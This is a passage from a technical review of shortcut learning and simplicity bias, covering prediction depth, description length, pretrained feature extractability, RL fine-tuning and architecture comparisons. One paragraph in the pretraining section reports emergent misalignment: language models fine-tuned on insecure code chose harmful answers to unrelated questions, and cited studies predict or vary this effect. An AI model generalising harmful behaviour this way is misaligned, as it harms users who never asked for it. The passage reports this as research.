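Lim and colleagues' result is compatible with the max-margin account because the two concern different data. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core feature always equals the label, so squared loss has a perfect solution that does not use the shortcut. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, the examples vary so much that even the rule with the smallest squared error neglects the rare cluster. Penalising large margins should therefore help most when the core feature is clean, and much less when it is noisy and rarely needed.

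### When the core feature is easier

If learning speed matters this much, a spurious feature should do little harm when the core feature is easier to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. They call a spurious feature harmful to a particular model if breaking the feature's link with the label would make the training labels harder for that model to predict, and benign otherwise. A workshop version of the same work, *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, reserves the word "shortcut" for spurious features that are easier than the core feature.

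They measure difficulty by *prediction depth*. At each layer of a network, they compare an image's activations with those of a set of training images and predict its label from the nearest neighbours. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction stops changing. A dataset's difficulty is the average prediction depth of its images.

To test the idea, Murali and colleagues stacked pairs of images and trained a ResNet-18 to classify them. Both images perfectly predicted the label, and the lower one was the core feature. They then blanked out the upper image and measured accuracy on what remained:

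| Upper image (spurious) | Depth | Lower image (core) | Depth | Accuracy on core alone (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car | 6.8 | Coat or dress | 3.9 | 99.0 |
| Handwritten digit | 2.2 | Coat or dress | 3.9 | 50.8 |
| Aeroplane or car | 6.8 | Japanese character | 5.0 | 98.3 |
| Handwritten digit | 2.2 | Japanese character | 5.0 | 50.5 |
| Aeroplane or car | 6.8 | Handwritten digit | 2.2 | 99.5 |
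| Japanese character with a white patch in one class | 1.1 | Handwritten digit | 2.2 | 68.8 |

When the upper image was harder than the lower one, the network did not need it. When the upper image was easier, accuracy without it fell to chance in two cases and partway to chance in the third. The third result had a spread of 20 percentage points over four runs, so an advantage in depth did not always lead to the same degree of reliance.

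Murali and colleagues ranked the image sets by the depth of each set separately, so the prediction is not circular. Blanking out half the image cannot explain the failures, because the networks trained with aeroplanes and cars coped with it. But all the spurious features were perfectly predictive, so the experiment does not show how much easier a less predictive feature must be for a network to rely on it instead.

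Every network scored about 99 percent or higher on held-out images with the same correlation, so accuracy on those images could not reveal the spurious feature. Murali and colleagues instead track prediction depth during training and treat a cluster of images with very low depth as a warning. They report that this exposed the spurious feature within two epochs (passes through the data) in all their experiments.

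A core feature can also be easy to learn, so a low depth alone does not identify a shortcut. The handwritten digits have a depth of only 2.2 even when they are the core feature. A researcher still has to check what the network is using. Murali and colleagues do this with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output.

Their definition also allows a feature to be harmful to one architecture and benign to another. They illustrate this with a white patch that appears on the left of even digits and on the right of odd ones. A fully connected network can use the patch's position, but a Deep Sets network cannot, because it processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position.

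### Early features that lose their lead

Networks also abandon some features they learn early. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied this by ordering the data's statistics by complexity. First-order statistics are averages, such as each pixel's mean brightness across the images in a class. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve larger groups.

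This ordering also fits the artificial features in earlier experiments. A single bit that equals the label shows up in the averages, the XOR of two bits only in the second-order statistics, and the parity of four bits (whether an odd number of them are 1) only in the fourth-order statistics.

Belrose and colleagues give a rough reason why networks should learn low-order statistics first. They write the network's average loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistic. The higher-order terms are divided by large factorials and so should contribute little at the start of training. They argue that gradient descent will tend to exploit the larger terms first, but they do not prove it.

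To test this, they trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on ordinary images and tested them on altered images at intervals during training. In one test, they changed the pixel averages and covariances of images from one class to match those of another. If the network relied on these statistics, it would assign the image to the new class. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10 percent, the ConvNeXt V2 convolutional networks chose the new class more than 40 percent of the time after about 1,000 training steps.

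They also generated images that matched a class's low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only first-order statistics than on images that also matched second-order statistics. By the end of training, the networks had become much less sensitive to both kinds of change, and accuracy often fell below chance. Network size made little difference.

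The Pythia language models learned in a similar order. Belrose and colleagues tested them on random text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words), or only in those of adjacent pairs. The models' loss reached its low point earlier on the single-token text than on the pair text. Both losses then rose. In the larger models they later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the statistics of a text from its earlier tokens.

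*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports another temporary solution in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. During the first few epochs, many neurons in the early and middle layers responded mainly to one class. The network's early and late layers also had similar activations, which suggests that it was still close to linear. Class selectivity then fell quickly, though not to zero. Suppressing it from the start reduced the network's final accuracy, but doing so from the fifth epoch made little difference.

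In these experiments, the early features left many errors. Average pixel colours do not reliably distinguish cats from dogs, so the network keeps learning better features from the examples it gets wrong. Qiu and colleagues' calculation showed that a shortcut that is right for 95 or 100 percent of the examples leaves little or no pressure to learn better features. The feature that is learned fastest starts reducing the loss first, but how long it keeps its lead depends on how much of the loss it removes.

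### What a fixed kernel leaves out

A fixed kernel can describe how fast a network learns patterns that its starting weights already make available, but not how training creates new features. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) lists several conditions under which the kernel changes and the network learns new features, including small starting weights, large learning rates, noisy training, weight decay and long training with cross-entropy. Many practical networks meet at least one of these conditions. Some functions can be learned only when the kernel can change.

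Small starting weights can make an early lead much larger than the NTK predicts. Suppose a network learns one pattern at twice the rate of another. With a fixed kernel, it has learned 90 percent of the slower pattern by the time it has learned 99 percent of the faster one. In a two-layer network that starts near zero, the weights for each pattern grow exponentially. While the faster pattern's weights grow from 0.0001 to 1, the slower pattern's weights reach only 0.01. With three layers, growth speeds up further as the weights get larger, and the slower pattern's weights reach only about 0.0002. These figures follow from the growth laws that Bantzis and colleagues derive, assuming the two patterns do not interact and the outputs remain small.

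Bantzis and colleagues prove that when a deep ReLU network starts with very small weights, its fastest way to begin learning uses mostly one direction in each deeper layer. They conjecture that the network then learns in stages, with the loss levelling off until another direction starts to grow. A shortcut learned in the first stage could fit most of the training examples before the core feature's weights have grown noticeably. The theorem covers only the start of training, so it does not establish whether the core feature catches up.

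The theory of very small training steps also leaves out the noise from training on small batches. Li and colleagues argue that this noise favours the core feature, while training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut. Their proof makes the strong assumption that separate parts of the network already handle the two features. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias.

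## Description length: the amount of data and earlier training

A network trained on little data may neglect a feature that it would use if trained on more. The simplicity of the feature's rule and the strength of its signal don't depend on the size of the training set, so neither can predict by itself how much data a network needs before it uses the feature. *Description length* can, because it counts the bits needed to state both a rule and the labels that the rule leaves uncertain.

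Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain the idea with two people. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule first and then only the information that the rule does not supply. If the rule gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0 bits when the rule is certain and right, 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, and 3.3 bits when *p* is 0.1. For *N* examples,

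description length = bits for the rule + *N* × average bits per label

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state, plus 0.5 bits to encode each label, while the core rule takes 1,000 bits, plus 0.1 per label. With two equally common classes, the shortcut would be right about 89 percent of the time and the core rule about 98.7 percent.

| Examples | Bits with no rule | Bits with the shortcut | Bits with the core rule |
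|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 2,250 | 2,250 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 |

The core rule takes 900 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.4 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 900/0.4 = 2,250 examples. With fewer than 200 examples, the shortest description is a list of the labels, which corresponds to memorising them.

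By the same arithmetic, if Bob knows only the backgrounds in Waterbirds, Alice still needs about 1,170 bits to send the 4,795 training labels. A rule that recognised every bird would save all of those bits, so it gives the shorter total description only if the rule itself takes less than 1,170 bits more to describe than the background rule. With ten times as many photographs in the same proportions, this limit would rise to 11,700 bits. If every background matched its bird, the bird rule would save nothing, however large the dataset.

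### Estimating the cost of a rule

In theory, a rule's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, but no general procedure can find that length. It would also poorly predict which rule a network learns. In Hermann and Lampinen's XOR task, naming the two relevant bits out of 16 takes about 7 bits. With 256 examples, a feature that is right 90 percent of the time leaves about 65 fewer bits of uncertainty about the labels than one that is right 80 percent of the time. An ideal compressor would therefore use XOR, but the network relied more on the easy feature.

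*Prequential coding*, which Voita and Titov call online coding, measures how much a rule costs a particular network to learn:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a network, its random seed and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends a first block of labels without any model, at 1 bit each if there are two classes.
3. Both of them train the network on the labels sent so far. Since they use the same seed and procedure, they get identical networks.
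4. Alice uses that network to encode the next block, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose she sends 800 labels in four blocks:

| Block | Labels | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

The total is 260 bits. If the fully trained network needs 0.1 bits per label, sending all 800 labels to someone who already had that network would take only 80 bits. The other 180 bits are an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe the rule. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, this estimate is the area between the learning curve and its final level. A rule therefore takes few bits to describe if the network can learn it from few examples. Learning speed, as used in the previous section, counts training steps rather than examples.

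Description length can also reveal differences that don't show up in a probe's accuracy. Voita and Titov probed ELMo, a pretrained language model, for parts of speech and, as a control, for tags assigned to each word at random. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe had to memorise the random tags word by word.

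Because Alice and Bob agree on the network in advance, a rule may take few bits to encode with one architecture and many with another. Prequential coding therefore measures the data and the network together.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch features at the points that description length predicts. Their networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments. In the first, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the second the colours were reversed. In some experiments, the rightmost column of pixels held a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each environment had its own bank of these patterns.

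The watermark alone carries no information about the label, but it identifies the environment, which determines which label each colour indicates. To use the watermark, the network must memorise every pattern in both banks and compute the label as the XOR of environment and colour.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using the digit | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy using colour alone | 75% | 50% |
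| Accuracy using colour and watermark | no watermark | 100% |
| Predicted feature with fewer examples | colour | digit |
| Predicted feature with more examples | digit | colour and watermark |

To estimate the description length of each rule, Marty and colleagues trained networks on images in which they had shuffled all the other features. They then measured how many bits per label each rule still left to encode on ordinary test images. They also counted partly learned versions of each rule as candidates, since a rough rule for reading digits takes fewer bits to describe than a precise one. They predict that a network will learn the candidate with the lowest total description length at a given dataset size.

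Separately, they trained new networks on the original images at many dataset sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. The observed switching point is the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. All the networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns. Networks moved to the digit with fewer examples when colour was a noisier guide to the label, and to the watermark with fewer examples when the digit was noisier. Having more watermark patterns delayed the move to the watermark. One figure caption gives the opposite direction for this last effect, but the formula and the main text both show a delay.

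More data can therefore help or harm. In Scenario A, it led the network to stop using the colour shortcut. In Scenario B, the network relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes, but with more data it switched to the watermark, which would fail in a new environment with new patterns. Marty and colleagues infer that there can be a range of dataset sizes in which a network uses the core feature. The two ends of that range come from separate experiments, since Scenario A has no watermark and colour alone is useless in Scenario B.

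These predictions are not circular, as some measures of availability are, because they don't use the answers of the networks whose choice they predict. But the description lengths were measured with networks of the same architecture, so the close match does not show that the data alone determine the switch.

Marty and colleagues list further limits. In their theory, each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, some of them perfectly predictive, so the theory predicts abrupt switches between rules. Real networks switched gradually, probably because they combined features near the switching point. Photographs also usually contain many partly predictive features that interact. The method takes a lot of computation, since every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch, so they used only small networks and simple images.

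The trade-off may also explain why networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments relied on a noisy linear feature and ignored the more accurate slabs. The linear feature left 10 percent of the labels completely uncertain. Each of those labels takes one bit to encode, which adds up to 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. If the slab rule takes a network over 4,000 more bits to learn than the linear one, the linear feature gives the shorter description, and a larger training set should reverse the preference. Shah and colleagues did not measure this difference.

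### Features that a pretrained network already has

Most language models are first pretrained on a large body of text, then *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining stores information about the data in the weights, which can reduce the number of bits needed to learn a complex rule afterwards. In the worked example above, suppose pretraining reduces the core rule from 1,000 bits to 200. The switching point falls from 2,250 examples to 250, although the fine-tuning data are the same. If pretraining instead reduces the shortcut to zero bits and leaves the core rule at 1,000, the switching point rises to 2,500 examples.

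Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this dependence on earlier training. They started from a known failure of BERT, a pretrained transformer. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT labels "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. In 90 percent of the training examples with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did imply the second. Yet probes can recover the core feature, who did what to whom, from BERT's activations with over 90 percent accuracy.

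Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict which feature a network will use. One is *relative extractability*, the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the core feature. A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. The other is the share of training examples that contain the shortcut but not the core feature and are labeled according to the core feature. In the remaining examples, both features are present or both are absent.

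The first test used a recurrent network with no earlier training that read sequences of ten symbols. The shortcut was the presence of the symbol 2. When the core feature was the presence of the symbol 1, which is about equally easy to extract, the network made no errors once 0.1 percent of the examples separated the two features. When the core feature was whether the first and last symbols matched, the network kept following the shortcut even when a large share of the examples separated the two.

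The measured description length of that last feature was about 398,000 bits, although listing the 200,000 labels one by one would take only 200,000 bits. The networks used for the measurement had overfitted the small early blocks and assigned high probability to wrong labels in the next ones. The figures are therefore better for ranking features than for estimating their true description lengths.

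For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues wrote 20 sets of artificial English sentences and fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The core feature was a rule of grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb. The shortcut was a simpler property that went with the grammatical sentences, such as length, tense or the presence of certain words. Each training set began with 2,000 examples, and the share of separating examples ranged from 0 to 50 percent.

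For each set, they found the smallest share at which the model classified almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). The table gives the rank correlation between that share and three measures. A negative correlation means that the model needed less evidence when the measure was higher.

| Model | Description length of core feature | Description length of shortcut | Ratio of shortcut to core |
|---|---|---|---|
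| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The ratio predicted the required evidence better than either feature's description length alone. For RoBERTa and GPT-2 the improvement was small, so most of the predictive power came from how hard the shortcut was to extract. The LSTM, the only recurrent network in the table, could learn the core feature by itself in just 11 of the 20 sets, so its result is harder to interpret.

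The share of separating examples matters because it determines how many bits the core rule can save. Among 2,000 examples, a model that uses the shortcut is left with about 21 bits of uncertainty if two are separating, about 140 if 20 are, and about 750 if 200 are. If none are, the core rule saves nothing, and only the description lengths of the two rules should matter. Consistent with this, Lovering and colleagues found that models used the core feature when it was easier to extract, even though nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured it over the shortcut.

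Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change while they measured extractability, so it reflects how few examples the pretrained network needs to learn a feature, not how well the feature can be decoded from a frozen network. This is closer to what happens in fine-tuning, which may be why extractability predicts the outcome well. They note that they did not show extractability to be the cause, since they compared features that already differed in extractability and did not change how extractable any one feature was.

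### Reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text and a reward score determines how its weights change. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with this method in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for writing a positive continuation if the core feature was present and a negative one if it was not. A separate model scored how positive the text was.

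The table shows what share of the prompts had to separate the two features before GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts containing only the shortcut.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | the word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
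| Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| Opening dash | even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles reversed. The dash took about 160 to 170 bits to describe, and the count of spaces took about 900. When the dash was the core feature, GPT-2 followed it even if no prompts separated the two features. When the dash was the shortcut, GPT-2 stopped following it only once half of the prompts separated them. Since both rows use the same pair of features, the difference cannot come from an unusual pair.

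GPT-2 sometimes avoided the shortcut without learning the core feature. It often earned a low reward on prompts that contained only the core feature, which it had not seen in training. In the task with spaces as the core feature, a high share of separating prompts also lowered the reward on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to always write negative text. They left out runs in which training failed on prompts with neither feature, and tested only one pair of features at a time.

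Reinforcement learning may also change pretrained features less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the two on the same data in Qwen and Llama models. Supervised fine-tuning introduced more new features specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the original ones. If that holds generally, pretraining should influence the shortcuts a model learns from rewards more than those it learns from supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison did not include shortcuts.

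### Easier to extract, but less used

A shortcut's extractability before fine-tuning predicts how much the model will rely on it, but after fine-tuning, extractability and reliance can move in opposite directions. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studies methods that train a weak model to pick up the shortcut, then use its predictions to make the main model focus on examples the shortcut does not explain.

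Extractability can be measured as compression, which is the number of bits needed to list the labels without a model divided by the number needed with prequential coding. The higher the compression, the more easily a linear probe can extract the feature. For word overlap in BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, compression was 1.4 with random weights, 1.9 after pretraining and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Debiasing raised it to between 3.6 and 4.9, and also raised accuracy on examples where the overlap is misleading, from 38.9 percent to between 53.2 and 75.3 percent.

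In six of seven comparisons across datasets and shortcuts, the methods that made BERT more robust also tended to make the shortcut easier to extract, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negative words in MNLI, where the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the individual values are uncertain. But when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened a single debiasing method step by step, the overlap shortcut again became easier to extract.

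A network may need to detect a shortcut to discount it. Some shortcuts are also needed to apply the correct rule. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports an experiment with artificial data in which these shortcuts stayed extractable even when they no longer predicted the label. Shortcuts with no role in the correct rule, such as added punctuation, became less extractable as their link with the label weakened. High extractability after training therefore isn't evidence that debiasing has failed.

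### The same fine-tuning data after different pretraining

Nobody appears to have repeated Lovering and colleagues' test on a current large language model, but several experiments from 2026 test the broader claim that earlier training changes what a model learns from the same fine-tuning data.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the causal evidence that was missing in 2021. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every model to compute angles between pairs of cities, using examples that stayed within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested the models on questions that mixed the two.

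The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of each other, and their median accuracy on new questions of the kind they had trained on was 0.89. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Changing the order of the fine-tuning data usually affected a model's score much less than changing the pretraining run did.

Yang and Park then changed the pretrained representations directly. They trained two poor models to match the internal activations of a good one before and during fine-tuning, which raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to match the good model's outputs instead left them at about 0.07. Matching activations also raised the accuracy of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a reasoning test from 0.256 to 0.403. Copying early layers had no effect. The experiment shows that pretrained representations affect how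 fine-tuning generalises, but not that they determine which of two known features a model learns, because it does not identify a shortcut that the poor models used.

The timing of the data also mattered. Some models were pretrained without any statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world. They still failed on the mixed questions after Yang and Park supplied those statements later, but they improved when given a copy of the representation from a model trained on such statements from the start.

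Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that a model's preference between a shortcut and the real task can change abruptly within one pretraining run. In one test, a prompt contains simple arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer to the next problem is 8, but a model that follows the pattern will choose 4. OLMo3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, scored 81 percent on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

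That test involves no fine-tuning, and *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extractability is hard to define when a model learns from examples in its prompt. But Wen and colleagues also took checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during pretraining, and fine-tuned them on the same data. Training on insecure computer code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. After identical training on mathematics, a checkpoint saved after 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3 percent on a set of difficult science questions, while one saved after 4.9 trillion scored 29.8 percent. More pretraining therefore does not reliably make the core feature easier to use.

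Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones, and two other experiments link it to the model's state before narrow fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on test questions before this fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained artificial models on different shares of misaligned examples, then gave them all the same narrow fine-tuning. When the narrow task was hard, the ratio of misalignment outside the task to misalignment on it rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned examples increased. When the task was easy, the ratio stayed between 0.27 and 0.31.

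Fine-tuning can also erase some differences between starting points. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) examined an extra stage of training on computer code between pretraining and fine-tuning. Models with this extra stage changed less during fine-tuning, especially in their last layer, but ended up with internal activations very similar to those of models without it. This is consistent with description length, because earlier training shortens only the description of the rule, which is counted once. The bits needed to encode each label are counted for every example, so they outweigh that saving once the fine-tuning set is large enough.

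## The same order of preference in different architectures

Because a cue's description length depends on the network that learns it, architectures trained on the same data could learn different shortcuts. In earlier experiments, AlexNet and ResNet-50 had the same preferences, as did fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. But AlexNet and ResNet-50 are both convolutional, and the other three networks were trained on data with no spatial structure. Scimeca and colleagues made a broader comparison on images, using a fully connected network, a convolutional one (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer.

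### Four cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca and colleagues mainly used DSprites, a set of images that each show one simple shape on a black background. It contains every combination of three shapes, six scales, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. They added four colours, which brings the total to 2,949,120 images. They let colour, scale, shape and orientation compete, using three classes of each because there are only three shapes. Position varied at random, so it carried no information about the label.

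In the diagonal training set, all four cues change together. The table uses the earlier, simpler case of colour and shape. It shows the answers of a network that relies only on colour (1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue). The three combinations the network saw in training are in bold.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (class 1) | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| Ellipse (class 2) | 1 | **2** | 3 |
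| Triangle (class 3) | 1 | 2 | **3** |

Only the bold answers also match the shape, so the network scores 33.3 percent on shape. In each of the other six cells, an answer can match colour or shape but not both. A network that matched colour in three of those cells and shape in the other three would score 66.7 percent on each cue. With four cues there are 81 combinations, and colour agrees with any given other cue in 27 of them, so a network that relies only on colour again scores 33.3 percent on each of the other cues.

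All three architectures preferred colour by a wide margin. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3 percent on every other feature, so they used colour almost exclusively. ResNet-20 also picked up scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

The second image set was UTKFace, a collection of 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had two classes here, so a network that relied entirely on one cue would be 50 percent accurate on the others. No single cue dominated, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten sets of random starting weights. The fully connected network's results varied somewhat more between runs on the faces, but its ranking of the cues stayed the same.

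They then removed the preferred cue from the set of competing cues. Scale became the preferred cue on DSprites and gender on UTKFace, and the order of the remaining cues did not change.

### Three kinds of agreement

Scimeca and colleagues infer a common cause that "depends solely on the nature of the cues, rather than the architectures". Their results support some versions of this claim better than others:

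- **Same first choice.** All three architectures put colour first on DSprites and ethnicity first on UTKFace.
- **Same ranking.** All three gave the same full ranking on UTKFace. On DSprites, only ResNet-20 revealed a full ranking while colour was available, because the other two hardly used anything else. The case for a shared order below colour therefore depends on the runs without colour.
- **Same degree of reliance.** The architectures differed on DSprites, where ResNet-20 used colour less exclusively than the other two.

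A shared ranking would show only that the differences between these architectures are too small to reorder these cues, not that the order depends solely on the cues. Colour is far easier to learn than orientation, so an architecture would need a strong bias to reverse that order. Two cues of nearly equal difficulty would be a stricter test, because a weaker bias could reorder them.

Scimeca and colleagues also trained the transformer with a different optimiser from the one they used for ResNet-20 and the fully connected network. The agreement on first choice is slightly more impressive as a result, since it held across optimisers as well as architectures. But the difference in degree between ResNet-20 and the transformer may not come from architecture alone. The comparison between ResNet-20 and the fully connected network is cleaner because the optimiser was the same.

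### Why simple cues might fill more of parameter space

Scimeca and colleagues propose that the common cause lies in *parameter space*, the set of all possible settings of a network's weights. Many settings classify the diagonal training set perfectly. Some classify every image by colour and others by shape, but no setting can do both, because colour and shape indicate different classes for a red ellipse. The colour and shape solutions therefore occupy separate regions. If the colour region is much larger, training is more likely to end there.

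The reason to expect simple rules to have larger regions comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They ask how often a network with random weights computes a given function *f*. A result from algorithmic information theory gives an upper limit:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

*K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's complexity in bits, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network. If *a* is 1, each extra bit halves the limit, so a function that takes 10 more bits to describe has a limit about 1,000 times lower.

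Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a small fully connected network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. Some functions appeared again and again, though even one repeat would be extremely improbable if all functions were equally likely. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that their lists of outputs compressed well. According to the curve they fitted, the most common function accounts for about 1 percent of all random settings, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. With ten billion samples, they could check only about the first eight of those orders of magnitude.

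Trained weights are not random, however, so Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent picks almost uniformly among the weight settings with no training error. A region's chance of being chosen is then proportional to its size. The gradient-based theories in earlier sections give a reason to doubt this assumption, because in those theories training pushes the weights towards some features much faster than others.

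Rules of similar simplicity can also have regions of different sizes. Amplifying one input barely changes a rule's complexity, but it makes most random networks respond mainly to that input. The formula allows for this because it sets only an upper limit on region size. It also allows architectures to differ, as Teney and colleagues found for tanh and ReLU units, because *a* and *b* depend on the network.

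### Parameter counts, basins and paths

Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is by training versions of ResNet-20 with different numbers of channels on all combinations of the DSprites cues, with one cue as the label. They took a cue's complexity to be the number of parameters in the smallest network that reached a training error below 1 percent.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
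| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

None of the networks they tried was large enough to fit orientation. Ranking the four cues by the network size needed to fit them gives exactly the order of preference, although two rankings of four cues would match by chance one time in 24. They did not estimate these sizes for the face photographs.

These counts are specific to ResNets. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 input values, so a fully connected network needs more than 12,000 parameters for a single hidden unit and could not learn colour with 1,200. Counts for fully connected networks might still put the cues in the same order, but the ResNet estimates can't show that, or that a cue's simplicity is independent of architecture.

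The basin experiment measures how much a trained network's weights can be changed before retraining leads to a different solution. Training on the diagonal set rarely produces a network that follows orientation, so Scimeca and colleagues first trained a ResNet-20 on all combinations with orientation as the label, and did the same for each other cue. They then added a random change to each network's weights, retrained it on the diagonal set for 50 epochs, and checked which cue it followed. A cue has a larger basin if the network still follows it after a larger change.

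Networks that started near a colour solution stayed with colour even after large changes, while those that started near a shape, scale or orientation solution gradually switched to colour as the change grew. Colour had the largest basin, followed by shape, scale and orientation. ResNet-20 preferred colour, then scale, shape and orientation, so the two middle cues are reversed. Scimeca and colleagues write that the basins "largely" follow the preferences, which is fair for colour and orientation, but basin size would have wrongly predicted shape as the second preference. On UTKFace the two orders matched, although the retrained networks did not settle on a clear cue within the 50 epochs.

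The path experiment joined pairs of solutions by a curve through parameter space along which the loss on the diagonal set stayed near zero. Networks along a curve usually switched once, and quickly, from one cue to the other. On the curve from colour to orientation, they relied on colour until close to the orientation end. On the curve from ethnicity to gender, they relied on ethnicity for more of the curve than on gender.

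These lengths are weak evidence about the size of regions in a space with thousands of dimensions, since a region can be long in one direction and thin in all the others. Distances also depend on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same, but alters how much a random weight change of a given size affects the output. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention the same problem for measures of how flat the loss is around a solution. Scimeca and colleagues found the loss flatter around solutions that use colour than around those that use orientation.

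### More cues and more architectures

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a similar test with more cues. Its images show a handwritten digit that varies in position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of cues, the researchers trained networks to report the first cue while the second matched it perfectly, then tested them on images in which the two cues no longer matched.

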